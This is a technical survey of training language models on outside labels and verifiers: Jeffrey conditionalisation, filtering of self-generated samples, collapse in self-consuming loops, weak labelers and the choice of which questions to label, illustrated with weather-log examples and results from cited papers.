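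*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this R as the target for training with a verifier, because it removes the wrong outputs and keeps the correct ones in the model's original proportions. The outputs it keeps include those that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Suppose the model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning in 20% of samples and by flawed reasoning or luck in 10%, and is wrong in the other 70%. If training reaches R exactly, the model is always right, but it gets there by flawed reasoning or luck in a third of samples, up from a tenth. If P contains only sound solutions, the label removes 1.20 nats of error and 0.41 remain.

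How often a model reaches the correct label through flawed reasoning depends heavily on how easy the label is to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares mathematics problems with a task in which a model reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. In the comparison task, the rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the solution space, which in the comparison task is only two options, so a random guess is right half the time.

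Mathematics may not be as safe as that comparison implies. *FAPO* (2025) reports that "flawed positives", correct answers that the model reached through unreliable reasoning, persist throughout reinforcement learning on verifiable problems. They speed up learning early on, since the model can't yet produce fully correct solutions, but may hold learning back later. Both findings could be right if weaker models guess more, or if the two groups of researchers judged reasoning by different standards.

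A label on the final answer can't separate sound outputs from lucky ones, because it gives both the same factor. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted outputs by whether the reasoning and the answer were correct. Lucky guesses received rewards similar to those for high-quality solutions, while sound reasoning with a wrong final answer received about as little as complete failures. Two reward models meant to judge the reasoning itself also gave scores that followed the correctness of the answer much more closely than the validity of the steps.

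The formula also assumes that x comes from Q(x|y), the distribution of the model's own attempts that happened to reach the answer. Showing the model the answer and asking for a solution produces a different distribution, because the model can work backwards from the answer. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that doing this in preliminary experiments substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

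### The same correction as a gradient

Real training takes many small steps instead of jumping to R. For a given label y, the average gradient over the model's outputs with that label is

Σ_x Q(x|y) ∇ log Q(x) = [Σ over x with label y of ∇Q(x)] / Q(y) = ∇Q(y)/Q(y) = ∇ log Q(y)

On average, training on the model's own wet entries moves it towards writing wet entries more often. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the equivalent result for correct answers, that the average gradient over correct samples equals the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate. This holds even though the label covers only the answer and not the reasoning that led to it.

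If the labels come from Q itself, these steps cancel on average, like those in plain self-sampled training. Subtracting that zero from the average over V gives

Σ_y V(y) ∇ log Q(y) = Σ_y [V(y) − Q(y)] ∇ log Q(y)

The step therefore depends on the difference between each label's outside frequency and the frequency the model gives it. In the town, the average push on the log-odds of "wet" is 0.3, the same as from real log entries, although here the model wrote every entry. The push shrinks as the model approaches the gauge's frequencies and is zero when the model matches them. Ma and colleagues use the same kind of difference as a reward. An answer earns a positive reward if people in the respondent's group give it more often than the model does.

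### Labels from a noisy instrument

Suppose the gauge is wrong on one day in ten, whatever the weather. The label is no longer a function of the output, but the error rates are known. If C(y|x) is the probability of reading y when the entry is x, the model predicts reading y with probability Q(y) = Σ_x Q(x)C(y|x), and Bayes' rule gives Q(x|y) = Q(x)C(y|x)/Q(y). The formula for R stays the same.

If V contains the true frequencies of the readings, then

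gain = Σ_x P(x) log [Σ_y C(y|x) P(y)/Q(y)] ≥ Σ_x P(x) Σ_y C(y|x) log [P(y)/Q(y)] = KL(P_Y||Q_Y)

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The model therefore gains at least the divergence between the actual distribution of readings and the distribution it predicts.

In the town, a gauge with these errors reports rain on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of days, while the model predicts 50%. The corrected model has R(wet) = 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692. The inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.120 nats, and the correction actually removes 0.163 of the initial 0.193 nats of error. A perfect gauge would have removed all of it in one round.

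### Jeffrey's rule

The formula for R is known in philosophy as Jeffrey conditionalisation, a rule Richard Jeffrey proposed for changing one's beliefs on uncertain evidence. Ordinary conditioning applies when someone learns y for certain. But a person who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight may only become more confident that it is green. Jeffrey's rule moves the probabilities of the colours to their new values and keeps the person's beliefs *given* each colour unchanged. In label-conditioned training, the gauge changes how often the model writes wet entries, but not the relative probabilities of different wet entries.

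*Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (Jacobs, 2021) compares Jeffrey's rule with one it attributes to Judea Pearl. In Pearl's rule, the evidence gives a weight for each label, and updating multiplies the old probabilities by these weights. A filter that keeps a fixed fraction of the outputs with each label follows Pearl's rule. Pearl's rule gives the same result as Jeffrey's when the weights are proportional to V(y)/Q(y). In the village, a filter with these weights keeps 36% of dry entries, 75% of rain entries and all snow entries.

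But the right weights depend on the current model. If the developer applies the same filter again to the corrected model, the share of snow rises to 33% and the label error becomes 0.096, slightly higher than before any training. A second round of Jeffrey's rule with the true frequencies would have changed nothing.

Jacobs proved that Jeffrey's rule never increases the KL divergence from the observed label frequencies to the predicted ones, even through a noisy channel, though the reduction may be small. In his example, a teacher expects higher marks when more optimistic, but no pupil scores above 5 out of 10. The update lowers the probability of an optimistic mood from 0.50 to 0.25, but the divergence falls only from 1.336 to 1.087. Changing the mood probabilities could not remove all of the remaining divergence, because 40% of the pupils score 1 or 2, and none of the three moods gives those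 two marks more than a 6% chance. Jacobs's proof used heavy linear algebra, and he left open whether an easier one existed. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, found one by showing that the update is a single step of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

Suppose the model produces a batch of K outputs, and we learn only how many carry each label. Given these counts, the batch has a new distribution in which the outputs are no longer independent. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) shows that, among all ways of producing K independent outputs, drawing them from the Jeffrey update R comes closest to the batch's new distribution in KL divergence. So R is also the natural choice for a developer who has only label counts.

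### Why R and not some other model?

Many distributions have the label marginal V. A model that knew one dry entry, one rain entry and one snow entry, and repeated them in the right proportions, would match the village's weather perfectly. R is the distribution with marginal V that changes Q least. For any candidate R′ with that marginal,

KL(R′||Q) = KL(V||Q_Y) + Σ_y V(y) KL(R′(x|y)||Q(x|y))

The first term is the same for every candidate, and the second is zero only if R′ keeps the model's distribution within each label, as R does. Statisticians call R the information projection, or I-projection, of Q onto the set of distributions with marginal V. By the same argument, R also minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(Q||R′).

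If V = P_Y, then P itself belongs to this set, and the divergences add up like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle:

KL(P||Q) = KL(P||R) + KL(R||Q)

When the model's distribution moves from Q to R, it gets closer to the truth by exactly as much as it moves, KL(R||Q). *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity for filters, where KL(R||Q) is minus the logarithm of the fraction of outputs that pass.

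R is not the only distribution that maximises the share of correct outputs. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always repeats one correct output gets the same perfect reward as one that keeps the full variety of correct outputs. To get R, training must also keep the model close to Q, for example by fitting it to its own filtered samples or penalising KL divergence.

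Sometimes a developer knows the frequencies of two labels, such as the weather and the season, but not of their combinations. Correcting the model's distribution for the second label usually disturbs the correction for the first. *The Benefits of Balance* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to alternate between the two corrections until the frequencies of both labels match. Survey statisticians call this raking, and each correction is an information projection.

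### What the derivation assumes

The label source must be exogenous because we need a reason to believe that V is closer to P_Y than the model is. A working gauge provides that reason whatever the model's current state. If the developer computes V from the model's own probabilities, the claim requires a separate argument that the model's errors are of a kind that the computation corrects. An exogenous source can still be inaccurate, in which case the gain formula gives the loss. The formula holds for any V, including one computed from Q.

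Coverage requires that Q(y) > 0 for every label that V supplies. Otherwise Q(x|y) is undefined and there is nothing to train on. Neural networks rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, but developers can only take a finite number of samples. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, 64 samples contain no correct answer 94% of the time, and the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* then skips the question. The most valuable labels are therefore also the hardest to use. V must also cover P. If the label source never supplies a label that really occurs, exact training gives that label a probability of zero and KL(P||R) becomes infinite. A high score can hide a milder form of this problem. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies labels that a system composes from predictions about parts of a problem, points out that a model can entirely ignore outputs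 that are rare in the training data and still be almost perfectly accurate on that data.

The new model never quite fits R exactly. Finite samples and imperfect optimisation, which make plain self-training drift, also cause errors here, and some targets are impossible to match even in principle. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (here P and NP are classes of computational problems), there are models and efficient filters for which no model that writes word by word in reasonable time can match R exactly. In their proof, the model writes a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, and the filter checks the solution. Generating from R would mean writing only solvable puzzles, so the new model would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before writing the solution.

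Much simpler filters cause problems too, such as one that rejects any text containing a forbidden word. Suppose a model starts half its texts with A and half with B, and the forbidden word follows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Only a tenth of the texts that pass the filter start with A. If a developer instead blocks the word as the model writes, half the texts still start with A.

When models fit R imperfectly, the choice of error measure determines which one ranks best. Dymetman gives an example with three valid outputs, to which R assigns 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate model is valid 93% of the time and keeps these proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 0.88 on a single output. The reinforcement learning objective is higher for the second candidate if the penalty on KL divergence is weak enough. Log-loss on samples from R is much lower for the first, whose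 divergence from R is 0.07 nats, compared with 0.91 for the second.

Finally, labels must relate to the model's text in the same way they relate to the world. If the gauge records drizzle as wet but a classifier labels the model's drizzle entries as dry, training will make those entries rarer when it should make them more common. Misjudging the gauge's noise has a similar effect. If the town model already has the correct probability of 0.8 but the developer treats the faulty gauge's 74% as the true rate, training will lower the model's probability to 0.74. If the formula uses the gauge's true error rates, the predicted readings match the observed ones and the model stays at 0.8.

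## How much outside signal does a repeated loop need?

With the true label frequencies, one exact round removes the whole label error. Most loops get their outside data in smaller doses over many rounds, and the model supplies the rest. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple version, in which a share a(t) of the training data in round t comes from the true distribution P and the remainder comes from the current model:

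Q(t+1) = a(t) P + (1 − a(t)) Q(t)

### How fast the outside share can shrink

Subtracting P from both sides gives the change in the model's error, Q(t) − P. Each round multiplies it by 1 − a(t), so after t rounds the fraction of the initial error that remains is

b(t) = (1 − a(0)) × (1 − a(1)) × … × (1 − a(t−1))

Since 1 − a is never more than e^(−a), b(t) is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the shares so far. If S grows without limit, the error tends to zero, even if the shares do too. If S stays finite and no round uses outside data alone, part of the initial error never goes away.

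If a(t) = 1/(t+2), the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter. After t rounds, the product ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … equals b(t) = 1/(t+1). A town model that starts at 0.5 for "wet", where the truth is 0.8, is off by 0.03 after nine rounds and by 0.003 after 99, when only 1% of the round's data comes from outside. If instead a(t) = 1/(t+2)², the outside share also tends to zero, but b(t) = (t+2)/(2(t+1)) falls only toward one half, so the model's estimate approaches 0.65 instead of 0.8. The outside data over all rounds adds up to about 0.64 of one round's training set.

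The same recursion describes the model's label frequencies in label-conditioned training when a rain gauge supplies a share a(t) of the labels and the model picks the rest. The model's distribution within each label never changes.

Finite samples add noise, which the outside data must also correct. Suppose the town model trains on N entries from the mixture each round and matches their frequencies exactly. With N = 100 and an outside share of 1%, each round includes one real entry on average, and the frequency of "wet" fluctuates around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. With N = 10,000 and the same share, the standard deviation is about 0.03. Zenil and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the mean squared error to vanish: the shares sum to infinity, and N(t) × a(t), the expected number of outside samples per round, grows without limit. The share of outside data can therefore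 go to zero while the amount keeps rising. Their example is a(t) = 1/(t+2) with N(t) = (t+2)². After 99 rounds, the town model would have trained on about 338,000 entries, of which about 5,000 were real.

But someone with 5,000 real entries could train on those directly. The frequency of "wet" in those entries would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, compared with about 0.04 for the loop. The mixture model can be used to work out how little outside data can keep a loop from drifting, but not to justify running the loop. The usual reason to run one is that a label or a verdict takes much less work to produce than a finished piece of text. As Zenil and colleagues point out, a proof checker or a measured result can constrain training without making up any particular fraction of the data.

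It also matters which facts the outside source supplies. Zenil and colleagues' experiment with hidden rules compared self-training with training on true bits at random positions. In a third arm, the learner selected which true bit to receive, choosing the one on which its leading candidate rules disagreed most. This learner reached 100% accuracy and identified the exact rule within 14 rounds in all 48 cases, compared with 88% of cases for random bits and 2% for self-training. Selecting the bits also cut the average time to identification from 7.3 rounds to 5.0. In this experiment, the true bits were never wrong and the learner could list every candidate rule. Neither is true of a language model trained on human labels.

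### A labeler that is mostly wrong

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ask how bad the outside data can be. They assume a fixed set of prompts and a program that can check whether a response to any of them is correct. The outside data comes from a *β-weak labeler*, which writes one response to each prompt it receives. For any set of these prompts, at least a fraction β of its responses must be correct, but β can be small. The labeler does not have to identify which responses are correct, and it may succeed only on the easiest prompts.

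The model in training is a *strong learner*. After training, the probability it gives to each response equals that response's share of the training data for that prompt, however rarely the prompt appears. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes k responses to every prompt, and the program checks them.
2. If a prompt has a correct response, the developer adds that response to the training set with weight 1.
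3. The developer sends all the other prompts to the labeler and adds its responses, right and wrong alike, with a total weight of α.
4. The developer trains the next model on everything collected so far.

Suppose the developer wants the final model to answer a random prompt correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. Amin and colleagues prove that T rounds are enough, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, if

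T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1  and  k ≥ [2 ln T + ln(number of prompts)]/β

Suppose the labeler is right one time in ten (β = 0.1) and α = ε = 0.05. The first term is 3.69/0.1 = 36.9, the second is 20, and the total is 57.9, so 58 rounds are enough for 95% accuracy. With 7,000 prompts, k must be at least 170. Over the whole run, the labeler writes at most about 70,000 responses, or ten per prompt, and the model writes about 69 million. A larger α makes the guarantee worse because it takes longer to outweigh the labeler's wrong responses, and at α = 1/3 the bound is 172 rounds.

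The proof follows a single prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, the model initially gets all of them wrong, and the labeler answers exactly a tenth of the unsolved prompts correctly each round. The first three rounds then start with 1,000, 900 and 810 unsolved prompts. Since the total weight α is fixed, each unsolved prompt gets a weight of α/1,000, then α/900, then α/810. If the labeler fails on our prompt twice and succeeds in the third round, the correct response has the largest weight and makes up 37% of the data for that prompt. In general, its share is at least β, however many failures came before. The next model therefore gives the correct response with probability at least β, and k samples will almost certainly include it. From then on, the developer adds a correct response with weight 1 every round. With α = 0.05, the first such addition brings the correct share to 99.99%.

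If α = 0, nothing from the labeler enters the training set, and if β = 0, everything that enters is wrong. In either case, a model that starts out wrong on every prompt never gets a correct response to learn from, which is a failure of coverage. The checking program is also an outside source, and a model that is sometimes right can improve with α = 0 by training on the responses that pass.

Two of the theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look. The first is that the strong learner fits every prompt perfectly, however little weight the prompt has. This is why the theorem holds for any positive α, even one in a billion. Amin and colleagues expect that a theory of imperfect learners would require some minimum α. The second assumption is that the weak labeler correctly answers at least a fraction β of every set of prompts, including any hard ones left at the end. Taken literally, this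 means that a labeler given a single prompt must answer it correctly, because β is positive. That is reasonable only if the labeler can put more effort into each prompt as the list gets shorter.

Amin and colleagues raise the objection that if a program can check any response, the loop is unnecessary, because one could run the program on the labeler's responses and keep the correct ones. With β = 0.1, this would solve 95% of prompts in 29 passes. They reply that β would soon drop in practice because the labeler would have answered the easy prompts first, whereas in a loop people could edit the improving model's near misses. They also argue that checks are easier to build for a model's own output than for human answers. Both points are plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover these claims about labelers and checkers.

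This style of algorithm is called boosting. AdaBoost, the classic version, combines many classifiers that are each slightly better than guessing, and focuses each new one on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. The loop here also focuses on failures, but it has a strong learner and weak data.

### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Amin and colleagues ran the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises). The labeler was the original pretrained Gemma. In each round it generated a fixed number of samples, 56,000 for the 7,000 GSM8K problems and 11,968 for the 374 MBPP problems, spread evenly over the problems it received. In version A, it returned all its correct responses to a problem, or one random wrong response if it had none. In version B, half of the responses it returned were wrong. Because the labeler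 is an old copy of the student, it adds only more attempts at the problems the student failed, and all the outside information comes from the answer key and the program tests.

One arm trained on all of the model's own responses, and another only on its correct ones. The full algorithm added the labeler's responses with α = 1/3. A fourth arm sent the labeler the same number of problems, but picked them at random rather than choosing the ones the model had failed. The table gives accuracy in percent after five rounds, along with the accuracy of the pretrained model and of a model given one round of ordinary training on human solutions. "Any of k" is the share of training problems with at least one correct answer among k samples (k = 8 for GSM8K and 32 for MBPP).

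| Training | GSM8K train, one sample | GSM8K train, any of 8 | GSM8K test | MBPP train, one sample | MBPP train, any of 32 | MBPP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 21.0 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 69.8 | 27.4 |
| Human solutions, one round | 37.0 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 92.5 | 99.7 | 25.8 |
| Own responses, unfiltered | 13.9 | 39.3 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 39.6 | 19.4 |
| Own correct responses | 49.7 | 72.8 | 37.1 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 32.0 |
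| Plus labeler A on failed problems | 57.4 | 84.3 | 44.6 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 32.8 |
| Plus labeler A on random problems | 54.2 | 78.3 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Plus labeler B on failed problems | 54.4 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 65.8 | 83.7 | 31.6 |
| Plus labeler B on random problems | 50.9 | 75.0 | 42.6 | 55.6 | 70.9 | 31.8 |

Checking answers accounts for most of the improvement. On the GSM8K test set, filtering alone gained 15 points over the pretrained model, and version A of the full algorithm gained 23. Of the extra eight points, about five came from the labeler's responses to random problems, and fewer than three came from sending it failed problems instead. With version B, focusing on failures added only 1.2 points. Making half of the labeler's responses wrong lowered the score by less than a point, so the algorithm does seem to tolerate bad data, as the theory predicts.

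On MBPP, the labeler helped the model solve many more training problems but not new ones. All five test scores from filtered training lie between 31.6% and 33.4%, and using random problems gave slightly better scores than using failed ones. Amin and colleagues suggest that 374 problems are too few for the model to generalise, which fits the collapse from 92.5% to 25.8% after training on human solutions. Their theory covers only the training prompts, so a lookup table would satisfy it.

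The experiments also depart from the algorithm, which calls for training on all the data so far. To save computing, each round instead continued training the previous model on only the new data. When the labeler focused on failed problems, its accuracy stayed roughly constant on GSM8K but fell over the rounds on MBPP, so β was shrinking there, as the objection about hard leftovers predicts.

### Why gains from a verifier level off

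*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyzes training only on correct responses. It treats each round as maximum-likelihood training on the outputs that pass a check, and derives finite-sample guarantees. Better models pass more often, so they get more training data from the same number of attempts, and for a while each improvement helps produce the next. For example, a thousand attempts yield 100 usable solutions at a 10% pass rate and 500 at 50%.

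The gain from each round, −log(pass rate), also shrinks as the model improves, from 2.30 nats at a pass rate of 10% to 0.11 at 90%. When nearly every attempt passes, extra data has almost nothing left to correct. The loop can also stall early or make the model worse, for instance when a weak model finds so few correct solutions that sampling error dominates.

A developer can get around a low initial pass rate by starting with easier problems. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* proves that, under certain conditions on the starting model, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of samples, moving from easy to hard problems has a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture of them. Difficulty should rise in moderate steps, because small steps gain little and after a large one the model still can't solve any of the new problems. Near a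 critical number of samples, the range of starting models for which this ordering provably helps changes abruptly. Experiments on a shortest-path puzzle and several mathematics benchmarks followed the predicted trends.

### Repairing outputs instead of rejecting them

Some outside sources can fix an output as well as judge it. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, study loops that train on the original real data plus repaired synthetic data. They describe the repair by a strength γ, which replaces the model's distribution Q with

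(Q + γQ*)/(1 + γ)

where Q* is the best model of its kind. This is the mixture formula again, with an outside share of γ/(1+γ). At γ = 0 there is no repair, at γ = 1 the result is half model and half ideal, and as γ grows it approaches the ideal.

Let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data in each round. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, their theorem guarantees stability when λ < (1+γ)/(2+γ) and the loop starts close enough to the ideal. Synthetic data must therefore be less than half the amount of real data without repair, and less than two thirds with γ = 1. Each round then multiplies the initial error in the parameters by at most λ/[(1−λ)(1+γ)]. At λ = 0.4, this factor is 0.67 without repair and 0.33 with γ = 1, so after ten rounds at most 1.7% of the initial error remains without repair, and 0.002% with it. At this λ, errors from finite samples and imperfect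 training add up to at most three times their one-round size without repair, and one and a half times with γ = 1.

The proof requires these limits on λ, but loops can be stable outside them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee for loops without repair to any ratio of synthetic data, provided the best model is close enough to the real distribution. When the best model matches that distribution exactly, the error factor is λ/(1+λ), the synthetic share of the data, as in the mixture model.

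Gillman and colleagues' experiment also falls outside the conditions of their theorem. They trained a model to generate human movements from text descriptions, and repaired its output with a physics simulator. With equal amounts of synthetic and real data, λ was 1, which the theorem excludes for every finite γ. After 50 rounds without repair, the model produced movements that matched neither the prompts nor the laws of physics, but with repair its movements were still good. The simulator only pulls a movement towards something a body could physically do. Apparently this was enough to prevent the collapse, even though the simulator has no access to the true distribution of human movement.

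### Executed and imagined outcomes

An outside source can also determine where a loop ends up, whatever the model predicted at the start. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a robot planner with several levels. The lowest level searches for short sequences of arm movements. The level above gives it a subgoal, such as moving a cup out of the way of a drawer. To choose good subgoals, the upper level needs to predict where the lower level will actually end up, using a predictor called a self-model. The self-model is first trained on demonstrations that always reach their goals, so it starts out predicting that every subgoal is reachable. The planner therefore skips intermediate steps and aims straight at the final goal.

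The researchers compare two sources of labels. An executed label records where the robot ended up, and an imagined label records where a model predicts it would end up. Their theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, a perfect model of the world, exact search and an executed label for every situation. The correct labels for each level depend only on the levels below, so the lowest self-model becomes accurate in the first round, the next one in the second, and so on. A planner with K levels therefore reaches the only accurate solution within K rounds from any starting point.

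If the self-model generates its own training labels, training can settle on many different sets of predictions. Suppose it predicts that the robot will land at h when the subgoal is g, and also when the subgoal is h. Training on these predictions changes nothing, whether or not the robot can reach h. A self-model that predicts every subgoal is reachable meets this condition, so the loop never corrects it.

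In simulation, five rounds of about 2,000 attempts each on LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks, raised success from 11.5% to 50.7% with executed outcomes and to 31.3% with imagined ones. The farthest goal the planner could reach half the time went from 27 steps to 179 with executed outcomes. With imagined outcomes, it rose at first and then fell back to 73. The imagined outcomes came from a separate world model, which had learned real information about the world from demonstrations. That probably explains why they helped, when the theorem's self-written labels would not.

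The later decline occurs because search favors candidates with high predicted values, and a prediction can be high because it is wrong. If predictions have noise with standard deviation σ, picking the best of N candidates can inflate the chosen prediction by up to σ√(2 ln N), which is 2.9σ for N = 64. Imagined labels pass this inflation on to the next round. Executed outcomes correct it at exactly the subgoals where the planner's predictions were too high, so even a limited number of real attempts goes to the predictions that most need correcting.

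### Matching frequencies or picking the best

The way a loop uses its outside signal can matter as much as the amount it gets. Label-conditioned training with fixed frequencies V stops changing the model once the model's label marginal equals V. A loop that repeatedly selects the highest-scoring outputs keeps changing the model until the outputs have no variety left to select from.

Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which the model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking an output x is proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is its score. This is softer than always taking the best one, and it is a standard model of how people choose among images from an image generator. When K is large, one round gives

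Q(t+1)(x) = Q(t)(x) e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r under Q(t))

After t rounds, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(t·r(x)), so small differences in score compound. For any K above 1, the average of e^r rises in each round by at least ((K−1)/K) · Var(e^r)/max(e^r). It can stop rising only when all the remaining outputs have the same score. If the initial model gives the top score positive probability, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to its top-scoring outputs.

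In the mountain village, it snows on 20% of days, but the model writes snow entries only 10% of the time. If readers like snow entries slightly better, by 0.5 on the scale of r, and have no preference among the rest, each round multiplies the odds of snow by e^0.5, or 1.65. The share of snow entries rises to 15% after one round and 23% after two, which at first looks like a correction. But it reaches 94% after ten rounds and approaches 100% as the loop continues. Training on true label frequencies would instead have brought the share to 20% and kept it there.

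Adding real data to every round keeps the loop from running away but changes where it settles. If half of each round's entries came from the real weather log and half from readers' picks, snow's share would settle at about 32%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the average of e^r stays above its level in the reference data and that the divergence from the ideal stays bounded.

When a question has one right answer and the verifier is strict, picking the best outputs and matching the label frequencies give the same result. Every correct output gets the top score, so repeated selection converges to the initial model restricted to correct outputs. One exact round of label-conditioned training produces the same distribution. The results differ when several answers should each keep some probability, or when the score also ranks the correct outputs.

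### Small label budgets

If a loop can work with few labels, it matters how many it gets and which ones. Several recent methods train on a small set of questions with known answers and a larger set without them. *DE-Venus* (2026) splits the problem into two parts, deciding which questions are worth labelling and building weaker rewards for the others.

*TraPO* (2025) rewards the model for matching the true answer on labelled questions and for agreeing with itself on unlabelled ones, for example by matching the majority answer among its samples. The labelled questions anchor the training. With labels on 10% of the data, the results were close to those with labels on all of it.

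A small share of outside labels can correct a model if the rest of its training data preserves its current distribution, but can fail if that data reinforces its errors. Suppose a model answers one type of question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%, and a tenth of these questions have outside labels. If training exactly fits those labels and the model's own samples on the remaining questions, accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% after one round and approaches 100% over many, as in the mixture model. If majority voting labels the remaining questions instead, they all get the wrong answer. Accuracy then falls to 10% and stays there, as long as the model can't tell which questions have outside labels.

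So these methods focus mainly on selecting which self-generated rewards to trust. *TraPO* uses a selection rule based on trajectories. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled questions to learn how the model's internal features differ between correct and incorrect attempts, then uses those differences to judge attempts at the unlabelled questions. It reports a gain of 4.1% over the strongest comparable methods, and it reports beating fully supervised training while using only 10% of the labels. A correct majority answer gives the same reward as the true answer, and an incorrect one gives a worse reward, so the advantage over full supervision must come from something other than better rewards, perhaps from leaving out questions that are unhelpful to train on.

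If labels are scarce, which questions should get them? A rough calculation combines the gain from a known answer with the chance of finding a correct sample to train on. With pass rate p and k samples, the expected gain is about

[1 − (1 − p)^k] × (−ln p)

With k = 8 samples, this quantity is largest at a pass rate of about 15%, where it reaches 1.38 nats. It is 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 50% and 0.36 at 1%. With 64 samples, the best pass rate is about 3%. These results agree with what *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) describes as a widely shared view, that relatively difficult questions give the strongest learning signal.

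But the developer doesn't know the pass rate before buying the answer, so developers usually label the questions on which the model seems least sure. If a question has a 15% pass rate and the other 85% of samples agree on one wrong answer, the question looks easy, and majority voting will reinforce the mistake. A label helps most on such a question and helps little where the majority is already right. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) therefore treats the choice of what to label as part of the training method, and combines the purchased answers with the model's own labels on the rest.

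*Smart Picks in the Dark* argues that *TraPO* wastes its labelling budget by choosing questions at random. Direct comparisons are more mixed. Amin and colleagues gained 2.6 and 1.2 points on GSM8K by focusing on failed problems, but gained nothing on the MBPP test set. They call random selection a strong baseline. In Zenil and colleagues' experiment, deliberately chosen questions saved about two rounds out of seven, but random questions eventually produced nearly the same result.

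Actively choosing outside data may help more once a loop has stopped learning from itself. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its own questions and took its most frequent answers as labels. Accuracy on the MATH competition problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. In an improved version that stopped early, adding outside data afterwards raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6% to 55.7%. They chose that data by fitting one small language model to question-and-answer pairs the solver had got right and another to pairs it had got wrong, then favoring outside examples that the second model predicted better than the first. These examples, which resembled the solver's failures, beat a random selection at every data budget they tried.

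*Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) argues that repeatedly choosing examples, labelling them and retraining can be unreliable with a small budget, because the value of an example depends on rewards not yet observed, and wasteful if the developer must first train on a large unlabelled pool just to decide what to label. It proposes choosing all the questions once, before any training or labelling, based on the model's internal activity during a single attempt at each.

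## How is training conditioned on labels in practice?

Exact label-conditioned training would replace a model's distribution Q with the corrected distribution R in one step, but developers can only approximate this. They filter the model's samples, reward the correct ones, put the answer in the model's prompt during training, or write the label into the training text so that users can later ask for outputs with that label. These methods can use nearly the same labels, but they train towards different distributions and fail in different ways.

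### Keeping the correct samples

Filtering is the simplest method. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), from 2022, has the model write one solution to each problem, keeps the solutions that reach the known answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats. ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues tested on Google's PaLM 2 models, draws many samples per problem. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 exercises from the APPS coding dataset. The researchers check each attempt against an answer key or a set of tests and keep at most ten correct attempts per problem. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on these, and the fine-tuned model writes the next round's samples.

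EM stands for expectation-maximisation. The hidden variable is the solution, and all the developer observes is that it was correct. Let p be the pass rate on one problem and let R be Q restricted to correct outputs. For any distribution S over correct outputs,

log p = KL(S||R) − KL(S||Q)

The expectation step sets S = R, which in practice means sampling from the model and keeping what passes. The first term is then zero and log p = −KL(R||Q). The maximisation step fits a new model Q′ to the kept samples, which makes KL(R||Q′) as small as possible. Applying the identity to Q′, whose pass rate is p′, gives

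log p′ ≥ −KL(R||Q′) ≥ −KL(R||Q) = log p

so the pass rate can't fall. The proof covers the training problems only, and it assumes unlimited samples.

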